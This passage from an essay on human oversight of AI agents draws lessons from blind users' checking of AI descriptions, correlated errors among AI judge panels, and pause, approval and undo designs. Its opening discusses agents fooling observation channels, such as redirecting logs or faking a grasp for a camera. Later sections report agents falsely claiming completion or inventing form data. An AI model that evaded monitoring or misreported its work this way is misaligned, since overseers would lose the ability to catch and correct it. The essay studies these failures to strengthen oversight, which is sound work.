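Overseers can protect such a record by storing it where the agent can't edit it. In the installation example, the log contained the output of the agent's commands, which the agent could redirect. If the operating system kept a list of the commands themselves in a file the agent couldn't edit, the user could see the redirection even though the error message was gone.

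But a channel that the agent can't alter may still mislead. The robot hand never touched the camera, and the video accurately recorded what was in front of it. Likewise, an agent could centre a page number within a small text box at the left edge of the page. A screen reader that announced "centred" would be reporting the setting correctly. In both cases the observation function *O* stays the same, and the agent produces a state that looks good through it. The thief in the vault who puts a picture in front of the lens does this too.

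An overseer is harder to fool if the agent can't predict which view the overseer will take. Suppose ten cameras surround the robot hand, and after each attempt people judge the video from one of them, chosen at random. If the hand can fake a grasp from only one angle, faking earns approval a tenth of the time, while a real grasp earns it every time. A hand that already grasps reliably therefore gains nothing by faking. But a hand that grasps the ball in only one attempt in twenty would earn approval twice as often by faking, and may never learn to grasp. Developers could avoid this by using demonstrations to teach the hand to grasp before they start to reward it.

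It helps to keep an accurate sensor out of training and use it only for checks, as with readings of activations. Developers can then compare the sensor's average reading with the agent's average rating in training to estimate how much the training ratings overstate the agent's performance. Hidden tests similarly show how much visible tests overstate a program's quality. An accurate view may be impractical to use every time, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full observations with many based on partial observations, which are easier to obtain.

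Evidence becomes harder to keep independent of agents as they do more of the surrounding work. An agent that maintains a company's software may also maintain the program that records its commands, so an overseer who relies on that log needs to know who wrote the logging program and who can change it.

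## Whether people can catch errors they cannot see

A system with no incentive to mislead still makes mistakes, and its wrong reports often sound just like its right ones. Blind people who use description apps have to tell the two apart every day, so their methods are a good place to start.

### How blind people check a description

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used apps that read text, name objects or describe scenes. All but one were totally blind. Only seven used an app built on a large language model, so most of the group's experience was with older and cruder software.

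Many participants tested an app on things they already knew. One tried Be My AI, the automatic describer in Be My Eyes, in a bar they visited often, and it named brands the bar didn't sell. People learned from these tests what an app was good for, and avoided using it for tasks where mistakes were likely and hard to check, such as looking for stains on clothes.

Testing an app on known objects shows roughly how often it is wrong, but not whether its latest answer is. To check a particular answer, participants used context and their other senses. Misreadings such as "dot corn" for "dot com" and "Heetos" for "Cheetos" caused no trouble because people corrected them without thinking. When an app described a package as an ice pop or an ice cream bar, one participant could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can.

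Context only exposes errors that sound odd, such as "Heetos". One app read the date "10/01" on a work document as 1 October when it meant 10 January, and nothing in the sentence revealed the mistake. Language models may make such errors more common, because they tend to fill gaps with something likely. The participant in the bar suspected that Be My AI had recognized one tequila, then labeled the next bottle as tequila too and made up a plausible brand.

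People also compared tools. One participant's two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat, which showed that at least one app was wrong but not which. Another participant used a more decisive test. They dialled the extension number that Be My AI had read out for their work phone and reached the school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong.

When accuracy or security mattered, participants planned to ask a sighted person they trusted. Otherwise they asked whoever was around, for example checking with the driver who picked them up that their shirt was the colour the app had named. *Say It My Way* (2026) describes similar habits among blind users of newer models. For medication labels and medical reports, these users preferred to check with a sighted person or several AI tools. One user would ask about a colour a couple of times to make sure, which can expose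 a random error but not one the model makes every time.

These checks take effort. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who asked chatbots for help with computer problems. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, they report that invented and contradictory advice gave these users more to verify. People can't check everything like this, so they need a way to tell which answers to doubt.

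### Confidence ratings

Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study disagreed about whether it would help if apps gave confidence ratings. One, whose app had mistaken their cat for a rattlesnake, would have liked to hear "10% rattlesnake". Another said they would look for a human reader if a scanned document got a low rating. But a third objected that an app can't measure its own accuracy because it has no original to compare its reading with. A fourth didn't want the extra information because, in their view, an app either works or it doesn't.

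Developers can partly answer the third participant by testing the ratings on photographs whose contents they know. If the ratings are well calibrated, they are useful even though the app can't check any single answer. But they may be less accurate on blurred or badly framed photographs than on the test set, and a model's own rating can be worthless, as it was for the activation oracles. A single rating for a whole paragraph also doesn't show which claim to doubt. One participant wanted the app to mark the uncertain places in a document.

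### Why people believe wrong descriptions

Researchers noticed overtrust well before chatbots could describe images. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which blind people assumed that automatic captions on social media were correct, and a 2024 study in which they identified only about half of an object recogniser's errors. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when blind and low-vision people accepted a recogniser's answer as right, they were almost as certain of the wrong answers as of the right ones.

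Users often blame themselves for errors. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that people were wary about medicines, but blamed low-stakes errors on their lighting or camera angle. This is reasonable because bad photographs do cause errors, but it means that users may retake the picture when they should trust the app less.

Users in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' studies showed some distrust of an older captioning app, rating their trust in it at 2.43 out of 4 on average, and were dissatisfied with its frequent errors. They trusted the GPT-4o app more, although 34.6% of its answers to follow-up questions about text and graphics contained false statements, which were hard to notice.

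People can learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose an old app is wrong 20% of the time and users notice half of its errors, while a new app is wrong 10% of the time and users notice a tenth. The error rate has halved, but the rate of noticed errors has fallen from 10% to 1%. Even a careful user who bases their trust on experience will trust the new app far too much.

### Nine descriptions instead of one

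Chen and colleagues tried to make errors easier to notice by automating the comparison of tools. They chose nine difficult images, including a map, a blurred medicine bottle and a photograph that invited a matter of opinion. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every image three times. Fifteen blind people, some of whom could perceive light, then had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or merely opinion. Each of them judged three images in each of these formats:

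- a single description;
- a list of all nine descriptions;
- an organised comparison, which merged the nine into one text with the variations marked (a table with a "marble or glass or wood top", for example) and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

The researchers, who could see the images, checked whether each claim that participants flagged was really false or speculative.

| | One description | List of nine | Organised comparison |
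|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Incorrect flags | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

(The correct and incorrect flags leave out claims that participants flagged as opinion, and a few irrelevant comments.)

In Chen and colleagues' study, people who saw several descriptions flagged four to five times as many claims without becoming less accurate. This matters because anyone can catch more errors by distrusting everything. The share of flags that were correct rose from 78% to 88%, but the rise may be due to chance because the first figure rests on only 23 flags. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) mentions an earlier system, ImageExplorer, that made blind people more sceptical of AI errors by letting them explore an image by touch,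 but scepticism alone doesn't show that they doubted the right things.

Participants also changed what they were looking for. With a single description, they flagged 13 of 24 claims because details were missing, and another five because the wording was hesitant. Neither is a good sign that a claim is false. One participant thought a description of a graph was very reliable because it never said "perhaps", although the graph was one of the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. With nine descriptions, inconsistency between them prompted about 95% of the flags. This occasionally misled people too. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

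The study did not measure what share of the errors people caught. Two correct flags per image would be an excellent result if the descriptions contained two errors, but a poor one if they contained twenty. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so part of the increase comes from having more errors to find. A person who flags an error that appears only in the seventh description has not necessarily become better at checking the first. To measure whether the extra descriptions help with that, a sighted person would have to mark every error in one description, then count how many of those errors people catch with and without the other eight.

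Because participants relied so heavily on inconsistency, they would probably have missed any error that all nine descriptions shared.

### When the describers agree

Suppose three describers answer a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether a footer is centred, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each describer's errors have a cause that affects all three, perhaps a misleading shadow or a gap in the training data that they have in common. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but the results are very different:

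| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| Some disagreement | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

An overseer who investigates every disagreement will catch 99% of any one describer's errors in the independent case, but only half in the shared case. The describers also seem more reliable in the shared case, because they disagree less often. Adding more describers won't solve the problem, since the shared cause would affect a hundred of them just as it affects three.

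Checks that use different senses can still be wrong for the same reason. Liu and colleagues built a map that people explore with a finger on a laptop's trackpad while an AI agent answers spoken questions about it. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it, and some checked the agent's statements about direction or distance by moving their finger to the place. This is a good way to catch an agent that misreads the map, but the agent and the trackpad use the same map data. If those data put a café on the wrong corner, both will give the same wrong location.

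### How often models make the same mistake

Researchers have recently measured how much different models' errors overlap, mostly on questions about text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

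Two later studies measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 if models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones.

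| Panel and task | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models, does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli: same nine, which of two responses is better? | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which response is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models, same task | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
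| Hossain and colleagues: those six and five small open models, same task | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The imaginary describers who shared half their errors have a correlation of 0.47, so that example is realistic for leading models. When one of these describers is wrong, another is also wrong 53% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

In Kohli's sentence task, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, and many items were ambiguous, so some of these errors are debatable. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. By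 a rough estimate, ten human annotators provide as much information as four to six independent ones.

Studies of other subjects have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

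Some of this overlap exists because certain questions are hard for every leading model. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for this, the average correlation between pairs of leading models fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 on the better-response task. The distinction matters to a developer trying to build a more varied panel, but an overseer is equally unable to see a shared error whether or not it comes from the question's difficulty.

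Free descriptions may expose more errors than multiple-choice questions do. Two models that can't read a dose may guess different numbers, and the difference would alert the user. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence about images. It describes a committee of several specially trained models that voted on each piece of text in a competition to find false statements in AI answers about pictures. The committee ranked first in three of four languages. The ranking shows that a panel can be useful, but not how many false statements all the members missed. None of the correlation studies used the kind of photographs that blind people take.

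### What this means for panels of AI judges

Developers often have several models judge an AI system's output and treat agreement as evidence that the verdict is right, but this evidence is weaker than the number of votes suggests. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons between two systems on 100 test items from one category, with ten small models judging each item. Counting every vote as independent made one system look significantly better in 79% of the simulations. Counting each item once reduced this to 52%.

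A single judge has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judging model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models because it marked them down where they were right and it was wrong. A weaker model judging a stronger one is therefore likely to be least reliable where the stronger model knows more.

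Using disagreement as a warning is often better than letting the majority decide. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about as often. A display like Chen and colleagues' organised comparison keeps the minority answers that a majority vote discards, which gives someone who can check them a reason to do so.

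As with sensors and proof checkers, a crude check that fails for different reasons can be more useful than another good model. If the three describers who share half their errors all agree about what is in a can, the chance that they are wrong is 5.8%. If a fourth describer with the same weakness also agrees, the chance is still about 6%. But shaking the can is an independent test, and even if it is right only 80% of the time, its agreement reduces the chance of error to 1.5%. If it disagrees, the chance rises to 20%, which may be high enough to justify asking a sighted person.

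Adding small open models to a panel of leading ones works on the same principle, because the two groups' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07) in Hossain and colleagues' better-response task. But the small models were also much less accurate. The mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate than the three leading models' vote on this task, and slightly more accurate on a set of safety questions.

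Hossain and colleagues recommend testing a panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes its members share. The participant who tried an app in a familiar bar did much the same. About 100 examples were enough for the team's methods, provided that the examples resemble the real work and the models behave the same way in both. A model that conceals its aims might behave differently.

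An overseer with limited access to a sighted person or an expert should also have that person check some answers that nobody disputes. If 5.8% of unanimous answers are wrong, checking 50 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error that the panel missed.

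## Whether noticing an error lets the overseer correct it

A channel can describe the footer perfectly and still not enable the Word user to correct it. The user has to learn that the page number is at the left margin before the document goes to the printer. They also need a point at which they can stop the agent or take over from it, and a way to restore an earlier version in case the agent has damaged something else. Finally, they need the words to tell the agent what to change, or a control they can operate themselves.

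Correction can also need less information than monitoring does. A user who can't tell what is wrong with a footer may still be able to undo the agent's last change.

The most direct evidence comes from blind people who direct computer-use agents. They often know what result they want, so many of their difficulties come from how they get information about the agent's work and how they control it.

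### Choices the user never heard about

In their week-long field study with four blind and low-vision people, Peng and colleagues found that the agent had wrongly reported 295 tasks as completed, for several reasons:

- In 113 tasks it simply failed, for example by choosing the "cheapest" item without sorting by price.
- In 107, the request left out something important, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or accepted the default.
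- In 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one.

One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours had the same price, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others. The participant could easily have swapped it, but had no reason to. In interviews about unclear requests like this one, 95% of the time participants had not realised they had a choice.

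The participants still liked the agent. In a comparison on selected tasks, they completed more tasks with it than with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

### An agent that stops to ask

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, which pauses when it detects a choice that belongs to the user. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It reads the page's structure and a screenshot, and identifies any "critical" actions. These carry out a preference the user has already stated, or reveal details needed to judge whether the request is ambiguous.
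2. It carries out these actions first. It would sort the drinks by price before asking about flavours.
3. It generates and answers questions about the request, such as whether several options satisfy it or whether something is missing.
4. If it finds no ambiguity, it continues.
5. If it finds one, it checks whether it has collected enough detail for an informed choice, and collects more if necessary.
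6. It pauses and presents the options in a form that a screen reader can navigate.

The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. About 60% of Morae's pauses were correct, and it made about 70% of the pauses it should have made. OpenAI's agent Operator had a similar share of correct pauses but made 59% of those it should have made. When a version of Morae checked for ambiguity at every step without planning ahead, only 33% of its pauses were correct, because it often interrupted before it had anything useful to tell the user. Morae's caution also made it less successful on tasks that needed no pause, where it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 56% for Operator.

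Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. The researchers had based both Morae and the agent in the field study on TaxyAI, an open-source agent.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Seconds per task | 56 | 87 | 129 |

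Morae took more than twice as long as TaxyAI but succeeded about twice as often. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent about 193 seconds per successful task with TaxyAI, 200 with Operator and 212 with Morae. The pauses therefore added little time per success, even before counting the time needed to clean up after failures.

Pausing may not be the only reason Morae did better than Operator. Morae also played a click when it pressed a button, a typing sound when it entered text, and a tone when it needed a decision. Operator worked in a remote browser and sent back pictures of it that participants could not check with their own screen readers.

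### Half-finished tasks

In the three-week study by Kodandaram and colleagues, the eight participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications through OLLA, software that lets a blind person direct an agent and review its actions with a screen reader. OLLA used GPT-5, which completed 52.5% of the commands. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. These figures, like those for Morae, apply only to the models tested, and much stronger models have since been released.

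GPT-5 left another 431 tasks partly done, completing 68% of the necessary steps on average. A half-finished task can be harder to correct than one the agent never started, because the user has to find out which steps remain. When asked for Arial at size 14, the agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. Repeating that command would do no harm. But in one Excel task, the agent created the requested sheet and then kept creating more, so repeating the command could have added another.

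Sometimes the correction was trivial for anyone who knew what was missing. When asked to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent opened the export options and selected PDF but never pressed the "Save" button. A user who couldn't find the PDF might search several folders for it, although one more click would have created it.

When the agent falsely reported that Word had no option for custom margins, a user who already knew about the option could insist on it, but someone who believed the report would have no reason to ask again. To help with such gaps in their knowledge, participants wanted agents to explain what was on the screen and which options were available, so that they could decide whether to act themselves or delegate.

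Some participants avoided the need for correction by not giving the agent tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. After it failed repeatedly at advanced formatting in Word, some also stopped trying similar tasks in OneNote. The 52.5% success rate therefore covers only the tasks that people were willing to delegate.

### Taking over from the agent

A sighted person can watch an agent move the pointer, then take the mouse and continue from the same place. Blind people mostly work by keyboard, so an agent that clicks through a program doesn't leave them a sequence of commands they can follow or repeat.

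For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 computer tasks. The sighted group completed 99% of them, in 92 seconds on average. The blind and low-vision group completed 85%, in 211 seconds. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% with a mouse and a full view of the screen, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% with a magnified view that showed part of the screen.

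The blind and low-vision participants were more careful than the agent. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking and often repeated an action to confirm its result, a habit the researchers call "verify-before-commit". If they selected the wrong item, they selected the right one and carried on, whereas the keyboard-only agent tended to replay a long series of commands or start again. After a dialog opened, it sometimes kept sending commands to the wrong window. In all three set-ups, the agent often did everything except press the final "Save" or "Apply".

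These differences make it hard for a user to step in halfway. To repair one step, the user needs to know where the agent is, and needs the agent to continue from the repaired state instead of starting over. Participants asked for agents that would narrate their actions, make them easy to undo, and take over routine steps when invited.

### Explaining each step

*Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes NeXUI, an August 2026 benchmark that tests whether agents can provide such a narration. In each of its 225 tasks, an agent must explain every step in language suited to nonvisual use. The explanation must fit the action and the current page, and the agent must not announce a change before it can observe that change. In 43 of the tasks, the agent must also stop and hand control back at a set point. For example, it may fill in payment details but must not press the final button.

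Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of three Gemini models in the trial, completed 44% of the 25 tasks and had an average explanation score of 0.74. The success rate may be too low, because each task accepts only one recorded path and a sensible detour counts as a failure. Because no blind people took part, the explanation score measures only whether the explanations met the benchmark's criteria, and a listener might still miss a mistake.

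An accurate explanation can leave out something the user would object to. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) describes a session in which a low-vision technology expert asked the browser agent Comet to fill in a form, and Comet entered made-up data without asking. Comet could have truthfully announced "entering the phone number" without mentioning that it had made the number up.

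Agents can also lack the information they need to give a good explanation. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a system for operating software through its accessibility information, notes that some programs give no reliable feedback after an action. The agent then has to guess whether the action worked, and it gives the user that guess.

### When the signal arrives late

Engineers have studied delayed feedback since the early space age, when they wanted to control machines on the Moon from Earth. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, had people operate a remote mechanical hand while he delayed the signals. Most of them spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a small movement, waited to see its result, and made the next one.

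This works well but takes time. Ferrell could accurately predict how long a delayed task would take from trials without a delay. In simplified form, the calculation is

T = T₀ + N × (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, *N* is the number of times the operator has to wait, *d* is the delay and *r* is the operator's reaction time. A 20-second task with eight waits, a three-second delay and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would take about 46 seconds.

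Delay does more damage when the operator can't pause to see the result of each movement. If someone pours a liquid with a remote arm and stops when the glass looks full, the arm keeps pouring until the command reaches it, and the glass overflows. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people steered a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. The experimenters set a pace to prevent them from pausing between movements, and delay increased both their errors and the time they took.

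Move-and-wait depends on the machine staying still between commands, but a computer-use agent keeps acting while its overseer listens. If the agent takes *a* actions per second, and the overseer needs *d* seconds to hear a report, understand it and press stop, the agent will take another *a* × *d* actions before the overseer stops it.

Some agents take few actions before a user can react. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study took 0.34 actions per second with a mouse, compared with 0.85 for the blind and low-vision participants. If a user needed five seconds to react, that agent would take fewer than two more actions, while one that ran ten commands a second would run 50 more.

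Speech can also fall further behind as the agent works. If an agent takes two actions per second and each action takes two seconds to report aloud, the user will have heard about 30 of the 120 actions after a minute. Short sounds like Morae's clicks would keep up for longer, but Morae plays the same click for "Save" and "Delete".

One solution for remote machines was to give them more independence. The operator sets a goal, the machine makes the quick corrections itself, and the operator supervises the results. People already use computer-use agents this way, so the agent, not the operator, must now stop and wait, and its designers must decide where.

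### Approving, pausing and undoing

An agent can stop before every step, stop only when there is a choice to make, or finish the task and let the user review it. Peng and colleagues' field study gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The 484 tasks the agent reported as completed averaged about 4.5 steps, and 182 of them involved an unclear request.

| Arrangement | Times the user must respond | Errors it could stop | Risk of routine approval |
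|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each step | About 2,200 | Any that the approval request reveals | High |
| Pauses at choices | About 250 | About 120 of the 182 caused by unclear requests | Lower, because the user has to choose |
| Review afterwards, with undo | 484 | Any that the user notices and can still reverse | Moderate, if "accept" becomes a habit |

(The figures for pauses apply Morae's error rates in testing to the mix of tasks in the field study, so they are only approximate.)

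Approval before each step lets the user refuse even an irreversible action before it does any harm, but the user also needs enough information to judge the action. A request to approve "add this water to the basket" wouldn't reveal that there were other flavours. The gloves that signalled to a blind driver which way to steer had the same limitation.

Most requests should also be approved. If an agent made a mistake in one step out of 200, someone who approved 40 steps a day would encounter a mistake about every five days. By then they might well be approving without listening. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that better agents could make this worse, because people trust accurate systems more and are then less likely to notice failures.

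Pauses interrupt the user less often, and the agent uses them to ask questions that the user can't answer with an automatic yes. But the agent pauses only if it recognises that there is a choice to make, so pauses would not help with the 113 tasks in which it simply failed and had no doubt to report. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision to pause with a score, so that an agent would stop more readily at a payment than while scrolling. The system would learn from interaction data how readily to stop for each user, though one participant wanted users to choose this themselves.

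A review afterwards can catch plain failures too, if the user can notice them and still reverse them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an undo button for each reversible action, regular snapshots of the work, and a "dry run" that shows the expected changes before the agent makes them. A user can't unsend an email, so the best remedy may be to send a correction.

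Undoing an agent's mistakes can destroy good work. Restoring a snapshot of a half-finished document would discard the two-thirds of steps the agent got right, and anything the user had typed since the snapshot. Undoing a single action would preserve the rest, unless later actions depended on it. If an agent inserted a table and then filled it in, the user couldn't remove the table and keep the contents in place.

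Software can sometimes undo a change before a person notices a problem. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) proposes this for agents that restyle web pages to make them more accessible. The browser would apply the agent's change and run an automatic accessibility check. It would keep the change only if the number of violations fell, and otherwise roll it back and send the findings to the agent for another attempt. This protects the user from faults that the check measures, but a change could pass and still make the page worse in some other way.

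Designers can combine these arrangements. An agent could ask for approval before irreversible actions, pause at choices, and log everything else for later review. One of OLLA's users wanted something similar: "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." This would reserve the user's attention for the steps where it matters most, but somebody would have to decide which steps those are. For example, a deleted paragraph is easy to restore while the document is open but may be impossible to recover a week later.

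### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with both monitoring and correction. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides understanding and monitoring the system, interpreting its output and staying alert to over-reliance, the overseers must be able to correct it. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, this means that they can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

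- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

These requirements are harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. A loan officer can disregard a recommendation, but a user can't reverse a payment the agent has already made unless the bank cooperates. A stop button may also interrupt an agent at a bad moment, such as after it has deleted the old copy of a file but before it has saved the new one.

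Awareness of over-reliance may not prevent it either. Someone who has to approve hundreds of steps a day may stop paying attention and know it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

The Article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases.

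Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a general assistant that edits Word documents would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require its developer to provide an undo button.

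## Whether a missing sense resembles missing understanding

Much of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from users who can't see the screen. For that evidence to apply to systems that nobody can understand, lacking a sense must resemble lacking understanding in the ways that matter for oversight.

The two situations have a lot in common. In both, a capable person has to act on reports about something they can't judge directly. The Word user and a manager whose agent has designed a database both do better if they know how the domain is organised, ask questions that fit its structure, and compare answers from different sources. Neither needs to share the describer's experience. For example, the Word user has to know that a logo can overlap a page number, but not what the overlap looks like.

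Colour is a domain that someone blind from birth cannot perceive. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, points out that they also can't touch, smell or taste a colour, and can learn about it only through communication. What they know about colour therefore shows how much an overseer can learn about such a domain through language and reasoning.

### Colour without sight

In 1690, the philosopher John Locke told of a studious blind man who said he finally understood scarlet, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* quotes the story, which Locke meant to show that no definition could give a blind person the idea of a colour. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color, understand it same way sighted people* (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes the modern version of this view, which holds that a blind person could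 learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding.

Bedny, Judy Kim and colleagues found nearly the reverse in experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people, which Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. When asked for the colours of 54 kinds of object, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also reasoned similarly about invented objects, such as a green gem used for power on an imaginary island. Nobody could have memorised facts about these objects, so the blind participants must have reasoned from what each object was and what it was for.

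Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The researchers compared participants' answers with those of a reference group of 40 of the sighted adults. The average correlation was 0.59 for the blind participants and 0.72 for the other sighted participants, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

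Another group had rated how much having many colours would help each object serve its purpose. These ratings predicted blind and sighted participants' estimates about equally well. In explaining their estimates, a sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, and a blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention.

The researchers asked a version of GPT-4 trained only on text the same questions. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of each group. It began its explanation about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. An overseer therefore can't assume that a describer has seen something just because it sounds like an eyewitness.

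### Reasoning from the kind of thing

Appearance is a harder test than the number of colours because it involves many particular facts. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave cards with animal names in braille or print to 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. In one task, participants sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

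| Sorted by | How easily sighted people put it into words | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

(The first column of figures is an index that rises when people need fewer words and choose the same ones.)

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. They should have agreed most about it if blind people mostly remembered what others had told them, because colour is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot and 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30%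 said that elephants have fur.

According to the title of a reply by Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. If so, the blind participants may have done badly on colour because the reports they had heard were poor, and not because people learn little from reports.

Reasoning from what kind of animal something is can also give a more accurate answer than looking at it. About 55% of blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily with the naked eye. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, by Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), notes that sighted adults in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare living things, whereas experts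 rely more on behaviour and ecology.

This kind of reasoning works best on typical cases, but most errors are exceptions. An overseer who knows how footers normally look will assume that the page number is in dark ink. That knowledge helps them decide what to ask, but they still need a report on this particular footer.

People may also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Similarly, an overseer who has read that an agent tends to delete old files may not think of this when the agent reports that it has tidied a folder.

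The differences in detail also appear in other tasks. In *Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences* (Mamus, Speed and colleagues, 2025), 30 people who were blind from birth or early in life and 30 sighted people expressed concepts through silent gestures and lists of features. The groups shared substantial knowledge but differed in the finer details, most of all for animals.

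### When there is no witness

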